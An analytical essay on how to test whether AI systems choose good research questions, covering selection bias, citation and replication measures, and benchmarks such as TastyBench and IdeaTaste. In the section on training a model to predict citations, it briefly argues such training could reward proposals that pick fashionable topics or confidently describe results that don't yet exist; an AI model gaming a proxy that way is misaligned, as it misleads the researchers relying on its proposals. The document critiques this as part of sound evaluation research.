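Studies of whether NIH review scores predict output face the same difficulty. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* summarises an analysis of about 130,000 funded grants, in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. Fang and colleagues reanalysed the 102,740 of those grants with scores in the top 20 percentiles and found a correlation of about 0.09 between score and output. The AUC for separating grants with above-median citations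 from the rest was 0.54, barely above the 0.5 of a random ranking. The scores' slight predictive power came mainly from the top two percentiles.

The narrow range seems to hide some of the reviewers' skill, but not very much. Running the formula backwards converts a correlation of 0.09 in the top fifth to about 0.19 among all applications. This figure is rough because citations don't follow a bell curve and nobody knows what the rejected projects would have produced.

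The narrow range suits Fang and colleagues' purpose, which is to find out whether an agency can sensibly prefer a proposal at the 8th percentile to one at the 15th. They conclude that the agency might as well draw lots within the top 20%. It would be a mistake to infer from the same data that reviewers can't spot a bad proposal, and Fang and colleagues accept that they can.

The few funded grants with poor scores don't fill the gap either, because NIH institutes don't choose them at random. Between the 30th and 35th percentiles, the institutes funded about one application in 16. Lindner and Nakamura explain that staff pick applications that stand out and often have them revised before funding them. If such a grant does well, we can't assume that the other 15 would have. A backtest could therefore penalize a system for ranking all 16 low, even if it was right about the other 15, because only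 the funded one has a recorded outcome.

### Published ideas and unpublished projects

If the published record misleads, a system that learned from it should do worse on projects that never went through the filters. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) provide a small test of this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They had a system read descriptions of two competing methods, such as two ways of breaking a chatbot's safety rules, and predict which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The system predicted results rather than choosing questions, but the filters affect both.

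The system was a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a search tool limited to papers from before June 2024. It got 77% right on 1,585 pairs from conference papers. Each of these pairs included at least one method published after that cutoff.

Wen and colleagues then tested the system on 33 pairs of ideas from unpublished projects, apparently the ones in Si, Hashimoto and Yang's experiment on untried ideas. These projects are valuable because each idea had a recorded result whether or not it worked. The system got 63.6% of the pairs right.

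The 13-point drop may come partly from a difference in subject between the two sets, and not only from learning from work that survived. The 1,585 pairs include computer vision and robotics, while the unpublished projects were all about prompting language models. The system scored 64.4% on 45 published pairs about language models, which Wen and colleagues had picked out to compare it with human experts. The drop from that score to its score on the unpublished projects is less than one point.

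With so few pairs, neither comparison is conclusive. The difference between 64.4% and 63.6% is compatible with a real drop of 20 points or a gain of about that size. The system got 21 of the 33 unpublished pairs right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

A system could also do well on published pairs simply by always favouring the newer method. A new method in a published paper usually beats the older ones it is compared with, since otherwise the authors would probably not have written the paper. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer or the older method had won. Their check can't cover new methods that did so badly that nobody wrote them up, and the 6,000 training pairs contain few of those, if any.

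### Getting the failures back

Preregistration is the most practical remedy for work that researchers finish but don't publish. Researchers file their question and planned analysis in a public registry before they see the results. A tester then has a dated list of questions that people pursued, and can ask the researchers about those that never led to a paper. Franco and colleagues recommend registries but doubt that they are enough, because authors still have little reason to write up a null result. They suggest respected journals for such results, or penalties for grant holders who never report. Registration also happens late in the research process, so a registry omits questions that failed to get funding.

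Rejected grant applications add questions that funders turned down. Some applicants do the work anyway with other money, so a tester can follow what became of it. But those who persist are probably not typical, and comparing their work with funded projects mixes the quality of the question with the effect of the money. The complete sets of submissions that Qian and colleagues obtained from two universities are better for studying what researchers wanted to do than for testing whether they chose well.

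A funder can make up for the missing outcomes by awarding some grants at random. Fang and colleagues mention that the Health Research Council of New Zealand already uses a lottery in one of its programmes. When a funder chooses among acceptable proposals at random, the funded ones are a fair sample of the whole group, so a tester can use their results to estimate what the others would have achieved.

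That works only for proposals good enough to enter the lottery. Lindner and Nakamura argue that a valid test of peer review would have to fund projects at random across the entire range of scores, without improving them first. The number funded this way could be small. Funding 1% of the roughly 32,500 applications that the NIH turned down in their data would have meant 325 extra projects, about 5% more than the 6,830 it did fund. But the agency would have to pay for work that its own reviewers had advised against, which is hard to defend to a legislature.

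The simplest remedy is to count unmatched questions as unknown instead of bad, which requires no new data. The TESS figures support this, since 115 of 221 completed studies had not appeared in a journal, though all had passed a demanding review. Researchers may also take up other unmatched questions after the window closes.

Scores become ranges if we treat unmatched questions as unknown rather than bad. Suppose later papers match 60 of system A's 100 questions and 45 of system B's. Counting the unmatched questions as bad gives A a 15-point lead. But if their quality is unknown, A has between 60 and 100 good questions and B has between 45 and 100, so we can't tell which is ahead.

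To narrow the ranges, the tester can investigate a random sample of the unmatched questions by searching registries, writing to likely authors and asking experts to review them. Suppose she looks into 20 from each system and judges that 5 of A's and 10 of B's were worth asking. If those rates hold for all the unmatched questions, A's total rises to 70 and B's to about 73. Samples of 20 are too small to show that B is ahead, but A no longer has its 15-point lead.

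## Do citations or replication show that a question was worth asking?

Even when researchers have published an answer to a question, the tester still has to decide whether the question was a good one, meaning that its answer would matter and researchers had a reasonable chance of finding it. A paper's record reflects the quality of the work and the attention it drew as well as the value of its question. The invented studies in this table show how a study can do well on one of these three and poorly on another.

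| Question | What happened | Citations | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a common sleeping pill harm memory? | A large, careful study found no effect | Few | Nobody tried |
| Does hearing foreign words during sleep help people learn them? | A small study said yes, wrongly | Many | Failed |
| Does losing sleep make a vaccine less effective? | A sound study said yes, in an obscure journal | None | Nobody tried |
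| Do people remember less after three nights awake? | A sound study said yes, as everyone expected | Some | Succeeded |

The first three questions were worth asking and the fourth hardly was, yet only the fourth does reasonably well on both measures.

### What goes into a citation count

Citation counts are the most common proxy because nearly every paper has one and it is easy to look up. They carry some information, since researchers usually cite a paper because they used it or had to respond to it. But the count also depends on the size of the field. A cell biologist has many more colleagues who might cite a paper than a number theorist, and biologists tend to list more references. A modest paper can also gain many citations if its topic suddenly becomes popular, because thousands of new papers will soon cite earlier work on it. Well-known authors find readers faster, and older papers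 have had more time to collect citations.

Testers can correct for field and age by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year. A mathematics paper with 12 citations, where the average is 4, scores 3. An AI paper with 60 citations, where the average is 40, scores only 1.5, although it has five times as many citations as the mathematics paper. HindSight's impact formula lacks this correction, so a paper from 2023 has an advantage over an equally good one from 2025.

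Normalising citation counts doesn't remove the effects of fashion within a field or the advantage of being well known. It can also remove part of what the tester wants to measure. Suppose a system chooses a more important topic over an exhausted one. It gets no credit for that choice if the tester compares papers only within narrow topics. Comparing papers across a broad field does give it credit, but also credits a system that merely follows fashion.

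The normalised count still measures how much other researchers use the work, which may have little to do with how good it was. In *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, Dougherty and Horne (2022) examined 45,144 articles in the behavioural and brain sciences and concluded that citation counts miss some signs of research quality.

### Papers that wait for recognition

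Some papers get almost no citations for years and then a great many. Researchers who study citations call them "sleeping beauties". Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, proposed a measure of how strongly a paper fits this pattern. It starts with a straight line drawn from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. If cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, the "beauty coefficient" is

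B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

where the sum runs from the year of publication to the best year. A paper that rises steadily along the line scores 0, and a paper that stays far below it for a long time scores high.

Suppose a paper gets one citation a year for ten years and 21 in the eleventh. Its line rises by two each year, and its B is 90. A fashionable paper gets 10, 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations in its first five years, then none, so its B is 0. The fashionable paper leads by 22 citations to 3 after three years, but the slow one leads by 31 to 25 after eleven.

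In a 1935 paper, Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete. Niels Bohr published a reply within months, but the paper became heavily cited only decades later. A backtest that counted citations over three years would have scored the question very low.

Such extreme cases are uncommon. According to *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016), papers with many citations usually get most of their credit within three to five years. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) describes a continuous range from mild to extreme sleepers, with long, deep sleeps much rarer than short ones. A three-year window may therefore be enough for most papers.

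Early citation counts don't misjudge papers at random. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined research articles published in 2001. They counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to unlikely combinations. Highly novel papers gathered citations slowly but were more likely than others to be among the most-cited 1% in the long run. Their citation counts also varied more, and many of them never became important.

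A short window therefore penalises a system for choosing unusual questions, including those that eventually prove fruitful. Gu and Krenn trained their network on citations gathered within three years, so it learned to favour combinations that succeed quickly. A tester who waits longer but searches only a paper's original field would still miss much of the success of the top sleeping beauties, which Ke and colleagues found became important in other disciplines.

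### TastyBench

*TastyBench*, posted online in December 2025, uses citations to test whether language models can tell promising projects from less promising ones. The researchers started with 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, published from January to March 2024, each with at least 20 citations. They kept 38 that proposed improvements to algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and ranked them by citation velocity, measured as average citations per month over the first 15 months.

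A language model then reduced each abstract to a paragraph describing the approach without the results. The model under test was given two paragraphs at a time and chose which project was better. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking with the Elo system, which rates chess players from their game results. A model's score is the correlation between its ranking and the ranking by citation velocity.

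The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and some weaker open models, and all did about equally badly. It didn't matter whether the researchers asked them which project to pursue, how to maximise citation velocity, or simply which paper they predicted had the higher velocity. Summaries of 300 to 400 words, available for 25 of the papers, didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.525 when it read the full introductions and methods sections, but those sections often discuss the results.

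The researchers treat 0.525 as a rough lower bound for superhuman taste and are confident that current models fall short of it. That conclusion needs a human score, which they don't have. The first commenter on the post asked whether a human researcher could do well on this test, and the researchers agreed that the missing human baseline was a key weakness.

There is some reason to think people would do badly. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) looked back at the papers submitted to a leading AI conference in 2014 and found that reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, though they had some among rejected ones. TastyBench also covers a restricted range, because it leaves out papers with fewer than 20 citations. It has only 38 papers, and a model that ranked them at random would score anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.3, so the test could easily miss a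 modest ability.

The researchers also note that citation velocity is an imperfect proxy because it may reflect access to computing power or the authors' prestige, and that all the papers describe experiments that worked. They found that total citations were probably the strongest confounder, but over a fixed 15 months, velocity and total citations are almost the same quantity, so the correlation isn't very informative. A more serious problem is that velocity favours methods that other people can use immediately. The researchers see this as an advantage because they want to know which work speeds up AI research, but it makes velocity a poor measure of a question's long-term value.

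The same commenter suggested a backtest in which models write their own proposals for about five topics, based on the state of a subfield at their training cutoff, and the proposals are compared with the research that followed. The researchers liked the idea but replied that it assumes actual trends are the right answer, which their own test also assumes to a lesser extent.

### Training a model to predict citations

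A proxy has more influence when developers train on it, because the model then learns whatever raises the score. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict citations using 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and earned a reward if it picked the more cited paper.

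The table shows how one model, Qwen3-30B, improved. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orders.

| Pairs compared by | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at an AI conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

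GPT-5.4, which had none of this training, got 81.6% on the first set. The trained model is much smaller and scored about one point higher, though that difference could easily be chance.

These scores look far better than TastyBench's, but the task is easier. The pairs have large citation gaps and cover many subjects, whereas TastyBench compares moderately successful papers on one narrow topic. Abstracts also usually report results, so a model that reads "our method halves the error" is judging a finished paper, using information that someone choosing a question doesn't have.

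Tong and colleagues argue that the model has learned something general about scientific value, since the training also helped it predict reviewers' scores and online attention. They may be partly right, but the model could instead have learned what makes a paper appealing, which would help on all four tests. Online attention is especially weak evidence that a question was worth asking.

Their controls rule out some simpler explanations. The improvement remained when both papers were linked to the same faculty member and came from the same quarter and subfield, and when the two papers had similar topics. It also remained for papers published after the original models were released, so memory can't explain all of it.

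Tong and colleagues define impact mathematically as a paper's expected citations added up over all future years, but the papers from 2025 had little time to collect any. Success on that set therefore shows that the model can predict early citations. They acknowledge that papers with delayed impact need separate treatment.

A citation count can also reflect who wrote the paper, as one of their examples suggests. The model correctly predicted that a paper on Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a training algorithm, would get more citations than one on generating training data. Its reasoning was that optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer. But the algorithm came from Alibaba's Qwen team, which trained its own widely used models with it. The same idea from an unknown group might have been cited far less.

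Tong and colleagues then used a smaller trained judge to train a second model to propose follow-ups to highly cited papers. The model wrote several ideas for each paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was its share of wins. Three other language models chose the trained model's ideas over those from the model before this training 81.5% of the time.

Much of that improvement doesn't depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues used a judge without citation training, the resulting model still won 73.0% of comparisons. An even contest would give 50%, so roughly three-quarters of the gain came from training with a language-model judge, whether or not it had learned from citations. On follow-ups to later papers, the figures were 83.0% with the citation-trained judge and 70.5% with the untrained one, so the share was a little over three-fifths. Nobody carried out the ideas,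 and Si and colleagues' experiment showed how far ratings of ideas can fall once researchers carry them out.

Training of this kind would reward proposals that read like the abstracts of papers that quickly became popular. Matching pairs by field and date means the model can't earn more reward by moving to a larger field, but it still can by picking a fashionable topic within a field, choosing a method that many people can use right away, or confidently describing results that don't exist yet. The training would do little to encourage careful studies that might find nothing.

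### Replication tests the answer

Replication means asking the same question again with new data and checking whether the answer is similar. A mistaken finding can be cited many times, and replication can reveal the mistake. But replication tests the answer rather than the choice of question, and a poor question can have a very reliable answer, as in the study of people who stayed awake for three nights.

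Large projects have replicated enough studies in psychology, economics and other social sciences to give rough success rates. The newest and broadest is SCORE, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's replications of papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 54 journals.

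| Project | Number replicated | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals | 100 studies | 36% to 39%, depending on the criterion |
| Economics journals | 18 studies | 61% |
| *Nature* and *Science*, social science | 21 studies | 62% |
| SCORE, six disciplines | 164 papers | 49% |

SCORE counts a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Tyner and colleagues expected some shrinkage because they selected only positive results, which are more likely to be overestimates. They also applied 12 other definitions of success. Between 28.6% and 74.8% of papers replicated, depending on the definition, so a backtest that uses replication needs to fix its definition of success in advance.

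A single replication isn't conclusive, whether it succeeds or fails. Tyner and colleagues point out that a failed replication can be a false negative, or can differ from the original in a way nobody realised mattered. A successful one can repeat the original's mistake, such as using a faulty questionnaire. They add that nobody knows the best replication rate, because exploratory research should produce many false leads and an occasional big success.

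Suppose two research groups do equally good work. Their studies detect a real effect 80% of the time and report an effect 5% of the time when there is none. One group tests safe hypotheses, 80% of which are true, and the other tests long shots, 10% of which are true. About 98% of the safe group's positive results are real, compared with 64% of the long-shot group's. If replicators detect 95% of the real effects and wrongly confirm 2.5% of the false ones, the safe group's findings replicate 94% of the time and the long-shot group's 62%. The difference comes entirely from how likely the hypotheses were to be true. If a tester scored a system by replication, the system would do well by proposing things that everyone already believes.

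Replication also covers very few questions. SCORE began with 1,500 eligible papers, but researchers completed replications for only 164 of them, partly because each replication needed a willing team, the right equipment and enough money. SCORE excluded papers that claimed a null result, so the sleeping-pill study wouldn't have qualified. Someone backtesting 100 questions would find existing replications for only a few and would have to pay for the rest.

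Some checks on an answer take less work than replicating a study with new data, but they measure different things. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises SCORE's results. When researchers reran the original analysis on the same data, they got at least approximately the same result for 74% of 143 papers. When independent analysts applied their own choice of reasonable methods to the original data from 100 papers, 74% of their analyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% gave nearly the same numerical result. A paper that passes one of these checks may still fail to replicate with new data.

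### Do researchers cite wrong findings more?

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared Google Scholar citations for 80 papers from the first three projects in the table. By the end of 2019, papers that had failed to replicate had an average of 153 more citations than those that had succeeded, or about 16 more a year. This is the opposite of what we would expect if citations and replication both measured the value of research.

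The press release misreported this as "153 times more". Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, pointed out the mistake in a blog post also called *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024). He agreed with the researcher Carol Ting that one replication's p-value is a poor basis for labelling a paper "nonreplicable".

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. They note that experts who bet on the replications beforehand predicted the outcomes fairly well, so reviewers could presumably have seen the warning signs. They didn't test this explanation. A commenter on Gelman's post offered a simpler one. Strange results attract attention and are also more likely to be flukes, so the pattern could appear even if reviewers treated every paper the same.

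The pattern itself is also in doubt. Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed the data and found no sign that papers that failed to replicate had more citations. Raff objects, among other things, that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the citation counts equals their mean, when the mean was 438 and the variance over 500,000. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy calculated robust standard errors, which don't depend on that assumption.

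The choice of papers matters more. Raff found 139 papers in the shared data and couldn't work out how Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had arrived at 80. Probably the 139 are all the studies that the three projects replicated (100, 18 and 21), and the 80 are those on which experts had placed bets. That would leave out 59 psychology papers. Arslan and Eleftheriadou (2019), in *Revised*, had earlier analysed 99 papers from the psychology project and found no clear link between replication and citations. Papers that replicated had about 8% fewer citations, but the data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer to 30% more.

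Raff's first reanalyses pooled all the papers, which is a problem because *Nature* and *Science* papers tend to have both more citations and a higher replication rate than psychology papers. This alone could make successful replication appear to go with more citations. Raff recognised the problem and built a second model that treats each field separately. This model showed no relationship between citations and replication in psychology, economics or general social science. Papers that replicated had more citations in medicine and, in a separate analysis, in machine learning.

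The evidence suggests that in the social sciences, a tester can't learn much about whether an answer is right from how often people cite it. It doesn't establish that researchers generally prefer to cite wrong findings.

Waiting for replication results doesn't seem to make citations a better measure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of citations made after a paper failed to replicate acknowledged the failure. Von Hippel (2022) estimates that failed replications in psychology reduced citations of the original study by only 5% to 9% compared with successful ones, a difference that could be due to chance, and that fewer than 3% of articles citing the original also cited the replication. Counting citations over a longer period would keep adding credit for findings that had already failed to replicate.

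### When the two measures disagree

Citations and replication can rank the same two systems in opposite order. Suppose a tester compares two systems that each chose ten questions. The papers on system A's questions average 120 citations, and four of the ten findings replicate. The papers on system B's questions average 60 citations, and eight of the ten findings replicate.

The tester might combine the measures by counting citations only for findings that replicate. If each system's citations are spread evenly across its findings, A and B tie at 480 (4 × 120 and 8 × 60). The comparison then depends on how she values findings that fail to replicate. If she gives them half credit, because they drew attention to an important question that someone then tested properly, A wins 840 to 540. If she subtracts half their citations, because other researchers wasted time building on them, B wins 420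 to 120.

Later records cannot settle which rule is right. A foundation looking for new lines of research might reasonably choose the first, and a health agency deciding which treatments to recommend might choose the second. A single combined score hides this choice, so the tester should report the two results separately and state which kind of user each would suit.

Disagreement between citations and replication can be useful. If a paper has many citations but fails to replicate, that suggests people cared about the question but that it needs a better study. If a paper replicates but has few citations, its question could be trivial or neglected, and someone has to read the paper to find out which.

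### Other outcomes

Testers have several alternatives to citations and replication, each with its own bias.

| Outcome | What it gives credit for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later papers answer the question | Questions that researchers could settle | Easy questions do well, and the answer may be wrong |
| Later work overturns the premise | Noticing that an accepted claim is fragile | Rare, and irrelevant when the premise was sound |
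| Patents cite the work | Use in technology | Many valuable questions have no commercial use |
| Clinical trials test the idea | Possible benefit to patients | Slow, costly and limited to medicine |
| Experts judge it in hindsight | Value that no count records | Experts disagree and know how things turned out |

Checking whether later papers answered the question comes closest to what a researcher wants to know. A negative answer counts as much as a positive one, as long as someone publishes it, and the result doesn't depend on how many people read the paper. But a question about three nights awake is much easier to answer than one about the purpose of dreams, so this measure favours small questions unless the tester also has someone rate how much the answer matters.

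It is harder to overturn a premise by choosing safe or trivial questions, because the system has to question something that other people believed. But overturned premises are difficult to use as a measure in practice. In Mao's astronomy test, they were too rare to distinguish the original system from a simple template.

Patents show that somebody outside academic science found a use for the work. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated the beauty coefficient for 852,919 biomedical papers twice, once from citations in papers and once from citations in patents, and found a correlation of only 0.09 between the two. A paper that scientists ignored for decades may have been useful to inventors from the start, or the other way round. Patents can therefore reveal value that citations in papers miss, although companies also cite and patent for legal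 and commercial reasons.

Clinical trials come closer to showing a benefit. An early example from literature mining is the trial of fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome. But the existence of a trial shows only that someone thought the idea promising enough to fund. *The clinical trials puzzle* found that drug developers keep returning to familiar proteins. An unusual idea may therefore never get a trial, however good it is. A trial's result is more informative than its existence, but it again tests the answer rather than the choice of question.

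Experts looking back can recognise that the sleeping-pill study was worth doing even though it found nothing, and that a famous result was famous mainly because it was strange. But knowing the outcome may also lead them to overrate a lucky guess or underrate a sensible gamble that failed. To measure this effect, a tester could give two groups of experts what was known at the cutoff and tell only the second group what happened afterwards. If the second group rates successful questions much higher than the first does, its ratings partly reflect the outcome rather than the choice.

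Experts would still agree only to a limited extent. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of AI safety proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Even among judgments they felt strongly about, the estimated agreement between researchers was 77%. They judged the proposals in advance, and knowing the outcome might make them agree more without making them better judges of the original choice.

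People seem able to predict whether a finding will replicate. In SCORE, according to the Center for Open Science, two ways of collecting human forecasts predicted replication results with 76% and 78% accuracy, while none of three automated systems was consistently effective. A tester who can't afford replications could use such forecasts instead, but only to judge whether the answer to a question is likely to hold up.

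### The case for several measures

The best reason to use several measures is that their errors differ. If five measures each have a correlation of 0.3 with a question's true value, and their errors are unrelated, their average has a correlation of about 0.58. But if all five partly reflect popularity, so that the correlation between any two is 0.5, the average reaches only about 0.39. Combining citations, downloads and online attention would therefore help very little. Citations, replication and whether the question was answered would make a better set, because popularity doesn't affect them all in the same way.

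SCORE provides some evidence that measures of research quality can differ this much. Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, compared whether findings held up under the same analysis, under different analyses and with new data. The three correlations between these measures were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, though selection probably distorted one of them. Low correlations mean that each measure adds information, but they could also mean that the measures have no single quality in common, which would make their average hard to interpret.

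Comparing systems on each measure separately avoids that difficulty. A system that follows fashion should do well on citations but has no particular advantage in replication, while one that picks safe questions should do well on replication but rarely overturn a premise. If one system beats another only on citations, fashion remains a likely explanation. Neither fashion nor caution can easily explain a win on citations, answered questions, replication and blind expert ratings together.

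The tester has to choose the measures before the outcome window opens, for the same reason she saves the wording of the questions. With five unrelated measures and the usual 5% threshold, two equally good systems would show a "significant" difference on at least one measure about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). A tester who picked the measure afterwards could report that chance difference as a finding.

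## Is choosing what the field chose the same as choosing well?

If a backtest scores a system by whether later papers took up its questions, it treats the field's choices as correct, even when researchers passed over a better question.

An invented example shows how much agreement with a field's choices can differ from good judgment. A field has 100 open questions, of which 20 are worth pursuing. Over the next few years, researchers take up 40 questions, including 12 of the good ones. They choose better than chance, since 30% of their choices are good, compared with 20% of all the questions. Three systems then pick 20 questions each.

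| System | Picks that researchers took up | Good questions among its picks |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 8 (40%) | 4 |
| Picks only questions the field will take up | 20 (100%) | 6 |
| Picks only good questions | 12 (60%) | 20 |

The second system scores far higher than the third on the backtest, although the third found more than three times as many good questions. The third system still beats the random floor because the field's choices contain some information about quality. If researchers had chosen no better than chance, they would have taken up only 8 of the 20 good questions, and a system with perfect judgment would have scored the same as one that guessed.

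### What IdeaTaste measures

IdeaTaste, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, measures agreement with a whole research community instead of with single papers. It covers four areas of AI research: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (programs that learn to predict how an environment will change) and automated research. For each area, the researchers cut off the literature at the end of 2025 and used papers from January to August 2026 as the record of what the community chose. The number of papers in that record ranges from 1,136 for automated research to 5,188 for machine-learning systems.

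Six language models wrote proposals as agents, with up to 20 steps each to plan, search the frozen library and revise. They worked in four setups. In the first, an agent knew only the definition of its area. In the second, it also got a topic, and in the third, a list of the area's most common tasks and methods. In the fourth, it got a topic and could read other agents' proposals. Each combination of model, setup and area produced 300 proposals, and follow-up experiments brought the total to more than 90,000.

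Citation matching compares reference lists. The overlap between a proposal and a paper is the number of works that both cite, divided by the number that either cites. If each cites 20 works and they share five, the overlap is 5/35, or 14%. Each proposal's score is its highest overlap with any 2026 paper, and each 2026 paper's score is its highest overlap with any proposal. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the average proposal score and the average paper score, so a set of proposals that all imitate work in one area of the field scores poorly.

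For idea matching, a language model summarises each abstract in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A search finds the five proposals closest to each 2026 paper, and a judge decides, part by part, whether any of them agrees with the paper. Each part has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the fraction of human papers that match another human paper on that part, so rarer matches count for more.

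The table gives these fractions for machine-learning systems and the weights that follow from them. The last two columns show the shares of human papers that two of the models matched when given topics.

| Part | Another 2026 paper matches | Weight | Llama 4 Scout matches | DeepSeek-V4-Flash matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 1.8 | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 1.2 | 20.3% | 3.0% |
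| Approach | 4.0% | 4.6 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 3.8 | 0.9% | 0.04% |

Nearly three-quarters of the weight therefore goes to the approach and the plan, and only about 16% to the problem, the part closest to a choice of question. One 2026 paper, for example, addresses a delay in large models made of many "experts", too many to fit in memory at once. It retrains the component that selects experts so that it reuses those already loaded. One of the AI proposals addressed the same delay by predicting which experts a prompt would need and fetching them early. The judge matched the two on problem and motivation but not on approach or plan, which is worth about a quarter of the credit, and the scoring does not consider which method is better.

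Two other scores measure variety. Idea diversity is the weighted share of a proposal's parts that appear in no similar proposal from the same group. Citation diversity is higher when proposals cite many different works rather than the same few.

As a baseline for the scores, Zhong and colleagues ran the same procedure on the 2026 papers themselves, comparing each with all the others. The result, which they call the human level, is between 16.4% and 20.8% for citations and between 10.5% and 13.9% for ideas, depending on the area.

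### What the models matched

On average, the models reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. No combination of model, setup and area reached half the human level on either measure. The models' proposals were also more alike than the human papers. In automated research, the proposals Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite produced without a topic had an idea diversity of 13%, compared with 88% for the human papers.

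These figures depend on the judge, which did better here than in the tests by Li and colleagues and by Mao. Three people judged 40 pairs of summaries on automated research, and the judge agreed with their majority on 87.5% of problems and approaches but only 70% of motivations. The judge had marked about half the pairs as matches, so chance agreement is about 50%, and kappa is about 0.75 for problems and approaches and 0.40 for motivations.

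The models matched problems far more often than approaches. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is turning a recognised problem into a concrete approach, rather than finding the directions a community works on. But human papers also match one another more often on problems, and both models fell well short of the human level there. Llama 4 Scout reached roughly a third of the human level on every part. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell further behind on approaches, but in the table it reached only 6% of the human level on problems too.

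Zhong and colleagues also support their conclusion with labels for the task and method of each document in automated research. When DeepSeek's agents could read one another's proposals, they covered 94.5% of the uses of task labels in the human papers and 91.1% of the uses of method labels, but only half of the combinations of task and method. The labels are broad, though, and two studies with the task label "agent benchmarking" may address quite different questions.

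The two models trained before 2026 matched ideas at 26% of the human level, compared with 14% for the four released in 2026. This is good evidence that memory of the 2026 papers isn't raising the scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite allows a second check because its training data ends in March 2026. Relative to the human level, it did about equally well on papers from before and after that date.

The older models' lead doesn't show that they have better judgment. Most of it comes from Llama 4 Scout, because the other older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did about as well as Gemini. Llama could have scored well because its proposals were broad, which might also explain the small Qwen model's lead in the test by Li and colleagues. The judge was told to ignore differences in the level of detail, so a loosely described approach can match a precise one. Zhong and colleagues didn't measure breadth, but blinded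 reviewers gave Llama's proposals the lowest scores of any model for soundness, presentation and contribution.

### Is the human level a fair comparison?

Researchers writing in May 2026 could react to a model released in February, use a new tool, or read a paper that came out the week before, and so could hundreds of their colleagues. Papers that respond to the same news will resemble one another, which raises the human level. The agents worked from a frozen library and had none of this information, apart from whatever the newer models had picked up in training.

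Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't give the agents the same information the human authors had, because nobody can reconstruct what each author had read. All the agents search the same library under the same limits, which keeps comparisons between models fair. They say the human level should be read as a reference line for where research went, not as a competitor working under matched conditions. That is a more modest claim than their headline finding that models fall well short of the research taste of human communities.

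Their data suggest that news from 2026 isn't the main reason for the high human level. Researchers who published from January to March had probably chosen most of their questions in 2025. If news from 2026 made papers alike, these early papers should match one another less than the papers from April to August. In three of the four areas they matched one another more, for example 14.6% against 13.0% in machine-learning systems. The early researchers could still have shared things that no library records, such as conference gossip or a supervisor.

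The human level also comes from comparing each paper with more than a thousand others, while a model's group has only 300 proposals. Zhong and colleagues checked whether this mattered by having two models write as many proposals as there were papers. The models' scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level, so the number of proposals explains little of the gap.

The harder problem is interpreting the human level, which measures how much a community's papers resemble one another. The researchers who wrote those papers weren't trying to forecast anything. The human level would be very high in a field where everyone chased the same idea, and near zero in one where original researchers each worked on something different. Measuring how well people do at the agents' task would require giving researchers the same frozen library and asking them for proposals. The leaderboard's organizers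 could do this at its next cutoff.

### How well would old papers score?

Another comparison in the study shows how much credit the test gives for continuing earlier work. Zhong and colleagues scored the 1,136 papers on automated research against the frozen library, using the same judge and weights. Earlier papers matched 10.3% of their content, compared with 10.5% for other papers from 2026. Someone who submitted the whole library as "proposals" would therefore reach about 97% of the human level without a new idea.

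The library holds 30,264 papers, about a hundred times as many as the 300 proposals from each model. A suitable baseline would be the score of 300 old papers drawn at random. Without it, we can't tell whether the models' 18% is better or worse than they would score by copying old papers.

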